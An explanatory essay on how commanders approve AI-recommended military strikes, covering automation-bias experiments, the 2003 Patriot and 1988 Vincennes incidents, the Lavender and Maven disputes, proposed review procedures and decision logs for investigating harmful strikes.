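In an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, a fictional Australian officer receives a recommended target at 2:47 a.m. An ally's software recommended the target, with a confidence score of 0.94, from intelligence that the ally's analysts gathered over 16 hours. She has never met the analysts. She has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. She asks him whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and has to improvise the rest of the procedure. The strike goes as planned, but she thinks about it for the next six months.

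The score of 0.94 may tell her how closely the object matches the software's examples. It does not mean that the attack has a 94% chance of being lawful. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use and proportionate controls, but the article finds no published Australian standard for how an officer should handle such a recommendation. It therefore drafts five procedures that units could adapt:

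- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and a label for the source of its data. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising the strike.
- A designated person flags the recommendation if its data have an unknown origin or come from an ally, or if engineers have recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what the unit must document and can trigger a later review.
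- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set threshold, such as a certain probability of civilian harm. The unit decides that officer's rank and the longest delay it will accept.
- The legal officer puts five set questions to the commander.
- After the strike, the unit records the model, the score, the evidence used to verify the target and any flags. A higher headquarters combines these records and uses them to improve doctrine.

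The legal officer first asks whether the unit can identify the target as lawful using evidence independent of the AI. He then asks whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike regardless of the ally's standard. Finally, he asks what the commander would want to know if she had ten more seconds.

Five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. That is feasible only if the staff have prepared most of the answers, so the script partly serves to force them to prepare. The question about independent evidence is the most valuable because it can reveal that an officer has nothing except the software's recommendation. The last question is also useful because if she can immediately name something important that she does not know, she should probably not fire yet.

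The other procedures have clearer weaknesses. People can come to repeat a spoken exchange by rote, and may trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies even as they say its score aloud. A second officer adds little if he sees only the same screen and recommendation, although even that might have helped on the Gettysburg. The article offers drafts for units to try and gives no results from trials. It ends with a reminder to officers, "You can say no." Officers can realistically do this only if their superiors accept that they will sometimes let the 90 seconds run out and lose a target that turns out to have been genuine.

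### Supervising with the power to stop

Approving each target becomes harder as the number of weapons grows. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that a soldier who approves every strike by five drones is clearly in control, but that his role becomes more symbolic than real with 50 or 100. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, a soldier with five drones gets a request every two minutes on average. With 100 drones, he gets one every six seconds, and some will arrive at the same time.

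An armed force can move to supervised operation, in which the weapon attacks unless the person watching stops it. The officer decides when to switch the weapon on, what limits to set and how many people watch it. It is fair to hold her responsible for these choices, and for failing to intervene if she had enough time and information to notice a mistake. It would be unfair to treat her silence during a three-second engagement as if she had examined and approved the target.

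According to Sari, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980, can search for a threat, evaluate it, fire and assess the result without operator input during the engagement. Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system launches interceptors, or recommends launching them, under rules that people approved beforehand. Navies and air-defence forces accept this degree of automation.

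### A time budget for ship defence

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close to a ship. Using illustrative figures, suppose the ship's radar first detects one at 20 kilometres, and the crew and their computers need ten seconds to identify it. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must hit the missile at least three kilometres away to protect the ship from debris.

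| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection until it would reach the ship | 67 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Minus its flight over the last 3 km, when it is too close | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Minus the interceptor's flight | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Minus identification | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time left for the officer to decide | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |

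In 44 seconds, an officer could hear a report, ask a question and give an order. In six seconds, the officer could press a button but could hardly consider whether the object might be a friendly aircraft. These figures assume that the first interceptor hits. If the crew want three seconds to see whether it missed and then time for a second shot, the officer has about 36 seconds to decide whether to engage the slower missile. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to launch more than five seconds before the crew had finished identifying the target. If 20 of the slower missiles arrive together, 44 seconds allows about two seconds for each.

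An officer who insists on approving every shot against the faster missile will in practice approve whatever the screen shows. Her real decision comes earlier, when intelligence warns of an attack and she may have minutes or hours to consider whether to switch on the automatic mode. In that time she can find out when friendly aircraft are due back, give them a safe route, and restrict automatic fire to the direction from which she expects missiles. She should not rely on speed alone to tell missiles from aircraft, because a fighter jet can fly as fast as the slower missile in the table. She also has to decide when to switch the mode off, which is easy to neglect after a quiet night.

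If the ship later shot down a friendly jet in automatic mode, an investigator could reasonably ask the officer about each of these decisions, but it would make much less sense to ask why she did not save the jet in the last six seconds.

Her superiors can give her more time by sending an aircraft or another ship to help detect missiles. If it detected the fast missile at 40 kilometres, the officer would have about 28 seconds instead of six. A commander who sends a ship into a dangerous area without such support has already made some of the captain's decisions for her and should share the responsibility for the result.

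### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military expects similar pressure well beyond ship defence. According to the Bloomberg story in NDTV, a new chapter on the future in its revised targeting doctrine describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The second arrangement amounts to supervised operation. The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the changes "significant" and said they resulted from a process that took several years.

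When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The same day, the Pentagon announced new AI targeting tools and promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

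The doctrine and the statement do not strictly contradict each other, because the chapter concerns future systems and the official described present ones. But the assurance is weaker than it sounds, because it does not specify which decisions are "critical", and "in charge of every decision" is ambiguous. It could mean that a commander must look at each target and approve it before the attack begins, or that she accepts responsibility for whatever the software does while she watches, without having to look at the target beforehand.

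The doctrine makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. But if AI initiates more of the attacks, commanders will have less opportunity to influence each one while remaining just as responsible. To keep this fair, the Pentagon would need to specify how much warning a human monitor gets, how many engagements one monitor may watch and what happens if the link fails. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

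AI could also give the officer better grounds for a decision. The doctrine suggests using it to compare data from several sensors and corroborate a target, but warns against relying on its output without human oversight. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would be useful even if it only led to delays, because the officer needs to delay an attack on a wrongly listed building.

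### Authorising an attack in advance

Under the loosest arrangement, the officer sets the limits, launches the weapon and cannot intervene again. The Harpy, which hunts for radars, flies to a set area and can search for two and a half hours. It compares the signals it detects with a library of known enemy radars, attacks a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The officer decides which radars in the library it may attack, where it searches and when it flies. She must answer for whether these choices were reasonable, including whether civilians were likely to be near the radars. The Jerusalem Post article argues that commanders should not be blamed for mistakes they could not have anticipated or prevented, but are responsible if they send a weapon into an area full of civilians or define its rules too broadly.

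Critics object that such a decision is too remote from the attack to count as control. Sari does not think that autonomous weapons are always unlawful, but he bases a version of this objection on the first Additional Protocol. The Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. In his view, this duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will strike. An officer may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a particular vehicle is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When she launches the weapon, it has not yet found a vehicle, so she cannot have completed the verification. She also cannot fully assess proportionality, because she does not know who will be near the target.

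The ICRC wants people to make all the legal judgements when they activate the weapon, for every possible strike in the whole area and period. It favours tight limits partly because nobody could forecast every strike in a large area over several days. Sari replies that even a good forecast does not verify a particular object. If only people may make these judgements, and must make them before the object is known, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept. He would let machines carry out part of the verification, while the people who planned the attack remain bound by the law.

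This still leaves the problem of proportionality, and Sari considers three solutions. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, but this slows the attack and requires a working communications link. Software could make the assessment, but almost everyone agrees that current AI cannot make the value judgements involved. Or designers could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This is the most cautious approach, but it would make the weapon much less useful, and avoiding all risk to civilian property would be especially difficult.

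Defenders of advance authorisation reply that commanders have always authorised force whose exact effects they could not foresee. Filler notes that the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile all shortened the time for decisions and made commanders rely on authority delegated in advance. In his view, a commander who sets the limits of an autonomous attack delegates its execution but remains responsible for it. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, provided they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

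The reply is right that control does not require watching the final second. An artillery officer cannot recall a shell and may not know who has just walked into the field where it will land, but she knows which field she chose. The officer who launches an autonomous weapon may not know the place or the object, only a description that the object should match. A patrol ordered to attack any tank it finds is a closer comparison, but soldiers on patrol can notice that a tank is a museum piece with children climbing on it, and they can be held accountable for a decision to fire.

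Advance authorisation is therefore easier to defend for some weapons than for others. The Harpy identifies a radar by the signal that makes it a target, so what it attacks depends mostly on the officer's description. A weapon that identifies artillery from camera images relies on learned features, such as shapes, which may also fit a crane or farm machinery. Shorter searches are also easier to defend. Before a 20-minute search for radars over open sea, the officer could probably list everything the weapon was likely to encounter. If she could not do so for a two-hour search over farmland, she should shorten the search or use a weapon that lets her approve the target before it fires.

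## How well human approval works in practice

Human approval can prevent a wrongful attack only if the person giving it notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies, makes this less likely. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a tractor because her screen labels it a tank. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output when one should follow it. The officer might, for instance, ignore a correct warning that the supposed tank is a tractor.

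*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong guidance from a machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst makes an error of omission if she overlooks an ambulance in a drone video because the software did not mark it.

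### The West Point experiment

There is little direct evidence on how soldiers respond to advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

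Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right. Participants could then change or keep their answer.

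The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public | Trials included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| The same error, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
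| Did not switch to the correct answer the AI gave | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The first row understates how often wrong advice misled people, because it includes many trials in which the AI was right. The second row uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Cadets made the error less than half as often as the public on both measures.

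The third row, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion, probably overstates it. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the AI was right in only about half of the cadets' 516 trials, so 229 rejections would mean that the cadets refused correct advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who therefore had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence on automation bias but very little on aversion.

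The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what the researchers said about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was still going on. Among the public, the two figures were almost identical. An army would want its officers to behave like the cadets, since a tested system generally deserves more trust.

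Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI education explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. There is some reason for doubt, because cadets knew considerably more about AI than the public did, yet participants' background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice in the study. West Point also selects its students, so they may differ from other young people for reasons unrelated to its courses.

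The experiment has other limits. The cadets were not serving officers, and they took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake. Members of the public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became more familiar with AI in between. The design also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

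Perhaps most importantly, the AI was wrong about half the time, which no army would accept in a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen the software identify 500 targets correctly may therefore be less alert than the cadets, who often saw it make mistakes.

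### The nine-country study

The comparison group came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

The study's main finding was that people's chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice varied with how much they already knew about AI. The chance was 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain that people who know nothing about a technology tend to distrust it, while people who know a little tend to overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it.

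These percentages measure reliance rather than error, since the advice was often right and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. A more useful result is that participants who had done badly in the practice rounds used the algorithm's advice more accurately the more background in AI they had, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. The lesson for armies is that a short introduction to AI might be worse than none if it gives soldiers confidence in the software without teaching them how it fails.

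### Too much trust: the Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. About ten days later another killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, though nobody was hurt.

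In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes how he had warned against using its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. The Patriot works lower, in much more crowded skies. The army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but its confidence grew after the Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles in 1991. By 2002, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics later found that training had consisted of rote drills and given crews little practice in judgement.

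After the Tornado's crew died, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then made a false missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the officer had unknowingly approved a launch. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile destroyed the F-18.

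Semi-automatic mode did not reliably prevent such mistakes either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person approved firing on an aircraft that the system had misidentified. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The Patriot itself was also a problem, because it was poor at recognising the radio signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. This had already come up in exercises, and *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that a Pentagon advisory panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. After the F-18's pilot died, the military effectively took the Patriot offline, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. That protected friendly pilots, but it would have left troops exposed if Iraq had fired more missiles at them.

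### Too little trust: the USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Iran later sued the United States over the attack. The ship had an early version of Aegis, the system that the Gettysburg used in 2024. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

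A crew member detected a military identification signal and attributed it to the airliner, so the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal came from another plane, which was still on the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* describes how the crew came to believe that the airliner was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet, although it was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide.

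The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the data from Aegis's sensors were accurate. Both papers by Kahn and her colleagues go further and state that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected or failed to recognise this. However, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, gives almost the opposite account to Kahn's, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much. This account is hard to reconcile with the official finding that the sensor data were accurate.

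The crew relied too little on accurate altitude data, but there is no good evidence that they distrusted the computer. They may instead have found the display hard to read. Ding explains that it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on scratch pads. In the 1970s, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued for an indicator that would show this, but his managers did not listen.

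Ding also discusses a reconstruction in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing far away. If that happened, crew members who asked about the old number received correct information about the wrong aircraft. This part of the incident would then be closer to automation bias, because the crew would have trusted the number too much.

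A correct altitude reading might not have saved the airliner. The chairman thought it unlikely that the altitude reading alone determined the decision to fire, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual height. At most about 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and that decision.

The two cases still suggest that simply telling crews to trust their machines more or less would be bad advice. More scepticism might have helped the Patriot crews question a false report of a missile, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their system's measurements. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita link the difference to the two services' habits, since the army favoured the machine's decisions and the navy favoured those of its sailors. This is plausible, but a few accidents cannot show which habit is safer overall.

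### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is a decision-support system that the Israeli army has used in Gaza to search large databases for suspected combatants. Early press reports claimed that people had only seconds to decide whether to approve a strike on someone it recommended. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), reporting indicated that operators often treated its recommendations as if a human had made the decision, which, if accurate, would mean that their approval was little more than a formality.

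The Israeli army denies that its approvals work this way. It says it uses AI systems only early in the process, while gathering intelligence, and that other people then corroborate the target and legal advisers review the attack. Under its procedures, a commander has to consider the underlying sensor data, intercepted communications and when images were taken, and then apply professional judgement.

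Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin consider the claim that approvals took seconds "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

More careful review would make the individual reviewers look better, but it would not necessarily reduce mistaken deaths. If commanders accept targets who are 80% likely to be combatants, and that estimate is accurate, about one target in five will not be a combatant, even if a conscientious analyst spends an hour confirming that each one meets the standard. The commanders who chose the 80% threshold would have to answer for those deaths.

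Both accounts could be partly true, because units do not always follow written procedures and may behave differently under pressure. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from general descriptions of the software or the rules without also knowing how long reviewers had each file open, what evidence they looked at and how many recommendations they rejected.

### Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day

American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran in 2026. Just Security reports that this was ten times as many as they could process before they had the Maven Smart System. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes some 1,000 targets as "struck" in that time, which is a stronger claim, because a commander can still drop a target after selecting it. In a sworn declaration, a Pentagon official gave a figure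 of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of 500 a day. These figures don't show how many targets AI had recommended. No one has publicly attributed the strike on a school in Minab during this period to an AI error.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people can work at once and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance. The table shows how many people the army would need to review the recommendations if 1,000 new ones arrived in one day. It assumes that one person reviews each recommendation, that they arrive evenly and that nobody takes a break.

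| Review time for each recommendation | Staff-hours for 1,000 | Reviewers needed at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 84 |

Having 21 reviewers on duty at all times would take 63 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a lot for one headquarters, but not impossible. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 20 people using Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that saves so much labour could assign some of the people it saves to checking targets. If it still gives each target only a minute, its commanders have decided that speed or saving staff matters more.

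How many mistakes get through depends on both the software and the reviewers. If 10% of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the 100 errors let 20 through, while reviewers who catch only 20% let 80 through. These percentages are illustrative assumptions. Maven did much worse than the assumed 90% accuracy in early tests. According to Just Security, it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. Those tests are weak evidence about the current version.

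If cutting the review from 30 minutes to one minute lowered the share of wrong targets caught from 80% to 20%, the army would save 483 staff-hours and approve 60 more wrong targets. The real effect might be smaller or larger, so an armed force should measure it before deciding how long reviews should take.

Reviewers can also reject too many correct recommendations. If they rejected 10% of the 900 correct ones, the army would lose 90 genuine targets, some of which might be missile launchers about to fire. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless, so a reviewer's catch rate means little without the number of correct recommendations they also rejected.

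Marijan argues that when software produces recommendations faster than people can question them, human judgement risks becoming "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Repetition can have the same effect even when there is enough time. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with unclear error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. They became so used to doing this that one restarted the machine several times during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

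### The moral crumple zone

When approval fails, the person who gave it may take the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the system's reputation and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

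An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer whose order led to the F-18's destruction, because he had not stopped the missile after its launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence that the target was false looked clear only in hindsight, and the crews had done what the army trained them to do. The officer had given the wrong order, but other people had chosen the automatic mode and relied on a safeguard that failed if one person forgot which mode the batteries were in.

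The Vincennes case fits the idea less well. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported in 1988 that the leaked findings blamed the crew and not Aegis. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page official report and none to RCA, the company that built the system. But the crew received little formal blame. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs found no culpable conduct on board, and the defence secretary withdrew the one censure an officer had received. The chairman placed the principal responsibility on Iran. He also recommended making Aegis's displays easier to use, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the investigators did not ask anyone to explain why the displays had this design problem.

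Critics could reply that the idea gives careless officers an excuse, since anyone who approves a bad strike can claim that the software left her no real choice. That claim will be false in some cases. A reviewer who had 30 minutes and a clear photograph of a school bus should have to explain why she approved the strike. If she had only 20 seconds and a label on a map, the officer who set that pace has more to explain than she does.

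Designers and purchasers should be accountable too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a certification process that would open design choices to review before the Pentagon awards a contract. This would help an investigator find out who accepted a confusing display, but it would help less if a commander later used a well-designed system too fast.

### What might make approval work better

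Training is the most common proposal. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards that require users to show they understand a system's limits. According to a *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites, an officer who directed weapons on the Vincennes was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Better training would surely have helped him, but Ding doubts that it would have solved the ship's main problems, because even an excellent crew could have struggled with the ship's displays in combat. By the time crews could train on Aegis, it was too late to fix the flaws they found.

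Training should include realistic failures, such as a convincing recommendation based on an old photograph. Several military AI bills introduced in the US Senate in 2026 require training, but Just Security points out that the bills do not explain how that training should address automation bias. One of them, the WARP Act, would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of its personnel. An analyst who has spent years approving the software's suggestions may become worse at finding targets and spotting mistakes without it.

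Additional reviewers could catch more errors if they reach their judgments independently. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached this conclusion separately. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 errors. About four errors get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 do if the same misleading picture leads them to miss the same errors.

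A second reviewer should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as a recent photograph in addition to an intercepted phone call. Recording her own judgement before she sees the software's may also help. Participants in the West Point experiment did this in every round, which may have made them harder to mislead than an officer who sees the recommendation first. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiment did not compare the two approaches. Independent checks take time, so they suit a planned strike on a warehouse much better than defence against an incoming missile.

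A cap on volume would stop the software from producing more recommendations than people can examine. With six reviewers on duty and 30 minutes for each target, a headquarters could approve at most 288 targets a day. To approve more, it would have to add reviewers, or a commander would have to shorten the review and sign that decision. The cap would need an exception for urgent threats, and commanders might be tempted to call everything urgent. Neither the West Point experiment nor the nine-country study tested a cap, so the case for one rests mainly on arithmetic and what people know about fatigue.

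Armed forces could measure how well approval works by adding test cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. For example, a file might label a crane as a rocket launcher, and the reviewer would not know it was a test. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The software would have to remove every test case after the decision so that it could never lead to a real strike. The queue should also include difficult but correct targets, or reviewers could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

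The tests have to be realistic. Three weeks after the Vincennes incident, government auditors published a report on weaknesses in the testing of Aegis. According to Ding, crews in the trials could work out roughly when threats would come, from which direction, and what type they would be. There also have to be enough test cases. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to 71% to 87%. At 30 minutes each, 100 test cases would take 50 staff-hours, which an army could spread over several weeks.

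Test cases alone would not make a tired reviewer more careful, although knowing that any file might be a test could help. They would also show the commander what share of planted errors her reviewers catch, which she could not easily ignore. If she learned on Monday that they were catching only 20% and still approved 1,000 targets on Tuesday, an investigator could ask her why.

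## Records and investigations after a harmful strike

Before an investigator can ask an officer why she approved a strike, he has to establish that she approved it and what she saw at the time. If software recommended the target, the system's automatic log should contain much of this information. The officer's memory is a poor substitute, especially if she approved 40 other targets the same day.

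### What a decision log should contain

In this invented example, a drone destroys a construction crane that software had labelled as a rocket launcher. An investigator could use the log entry below to trace the strike to a human decision.

| Item | Example entry | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2, retrained nine days earlier | Whether anyone had tested and approved this version |
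| Input data | Two satellite images, the newer one 16 months old | Whether the information was out of date |
| Recommendation and confidence | Rocket launcher, 0.81 | What the officer saw on her screen |
| Alternatives shown | Crane, 0.15, on a second page that she did not open | Whether she could have seen the right answer |
| Time spent | File open for 48 seconds | The most time she can have given it |
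| Approval | Her name, rank and the exact time | Who must explain the decision |
| Limits in force | Minimum confidence of 0.80, set by the brigade commander | Whether she broke an order, and who gave it |

The log should also cover the recommendations that officers rejected, so that investigators can tell a careful reviewer from one who approved everything. Engineers need to keep old versions of the software so that investigators can rerun them on the same images. They should also save the original output, because some AI models give different answers to the same question. The unit that carried out the strike should not be able to alter the log. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that supports "independent review, not just internal record keeping".

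### What a log can prove

Filler distinguishes accountability from traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. He argues that AI can make decisions easier to trace because software can store the options it rejected, while human reasoning under stress leaves little record. This is true of the software's part in the decision. In the example, the log proves that the software considered a crane and that the officer never opened the page showing this.

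But the log does not prove that she understood the recommendation. She may have thought 0.81 meant an 81% chance that the attack was lawful, or overlooked the date of the images even though it was on her screen. She may have spent the 48 seconds studying the picture or talking to a colleague.

Investigators can get closer to what the officer who approved the strike understood by interviewing her, reviewing her training and comparing her other decisions. If she had rejected several recommendations that week because the images were old, she probably knew that she should check dates. An armed force could also require officers to type a short reason before approving a target. A reason such as "matches this morning's radar track" would help an investigator, but a busy officer might soon paste "target confirmed" into every file, which would be almost worthless. Her understanding could be decisive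 in a criminal trial, and it also matters to a superior deciding whether to retrain her or redesign the screen.

### From a report of harm to publication

Procedures vary between countries, but a full military investigation usually has six steps.

| Step | What happens | Why a case may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Report of harm | Troops, relatives, journalists or monitoring groups report deaths | The report lacks a time or place |
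| Initial assessment | Staff compare the report with strike records and video | They find no matching strike or too little evidence |
| Formal inquiry | A commander appoints an officer to interview witnesses and collect records | The commander considers the initial assessment sufficient |
| Findings | The officer explains what happened, and the commander accepts the findings or asks for more work | The inquiry stays open |
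| Referral | The commander sends possible misconduct to disciplinary authorities or prosecutors | The findings describe mistakes but blame nobody |
| Publication | The armed force releases a report, usually without its secret passages | Officials delay the report or keep it secret |

Well-known cases often end at the referral stage. After the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg incidents, the public learned of one withdrawn censure, one recommended reprimand and one captain's departure, which the navy would not fully explain. Less prominent cases may more often end at the initial assessment, where outsiders are unlikely to notice them.

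The type of inquiry can also affect whether anyone faces discipline. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The army's investigation recommended no disciplinary action, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. An official said the investigation had examined the facts of the attack, and that an inquiry into wrongdoing would have required a different approach. He said the army would have reconsidered if investigators had found malfeasance. However, investigators are less likely to find misconduct if they are not looking for it.

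### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 3 February 2024 an American airstrike in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, investigated his death with The Independent, a British newspaper. They concluded that he appeared to be the first civilian whom the US military had officially acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

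This conclusion combines two American statements. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a few weeks after the strikes, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that American officials wrote a letter of condolence accepting that they had killed al-Rawi by mistake. But when the reporters asked about AI, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

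Perhaps nobody recorded this, or the records exist but Centcom cannot easily search them. Either way, an investigator could not begin to examine what the software recommended or who relied on it. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the official's boast, unless he knew that AI had contributed to the operation but did not know which strikes it had contributed to.

Even a complete log might not show that AI was to blame. The strikes also reportedly killed 11 members of the Popular Mobilization Forces, an Iraqi militia alliance, and Airwars notes that American forces attributed some damage to a secondary explosion. So the software may have correctly identified a militia target with a student nearby. In that case, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had looked for bystanders or considered that the building might contain explosives.

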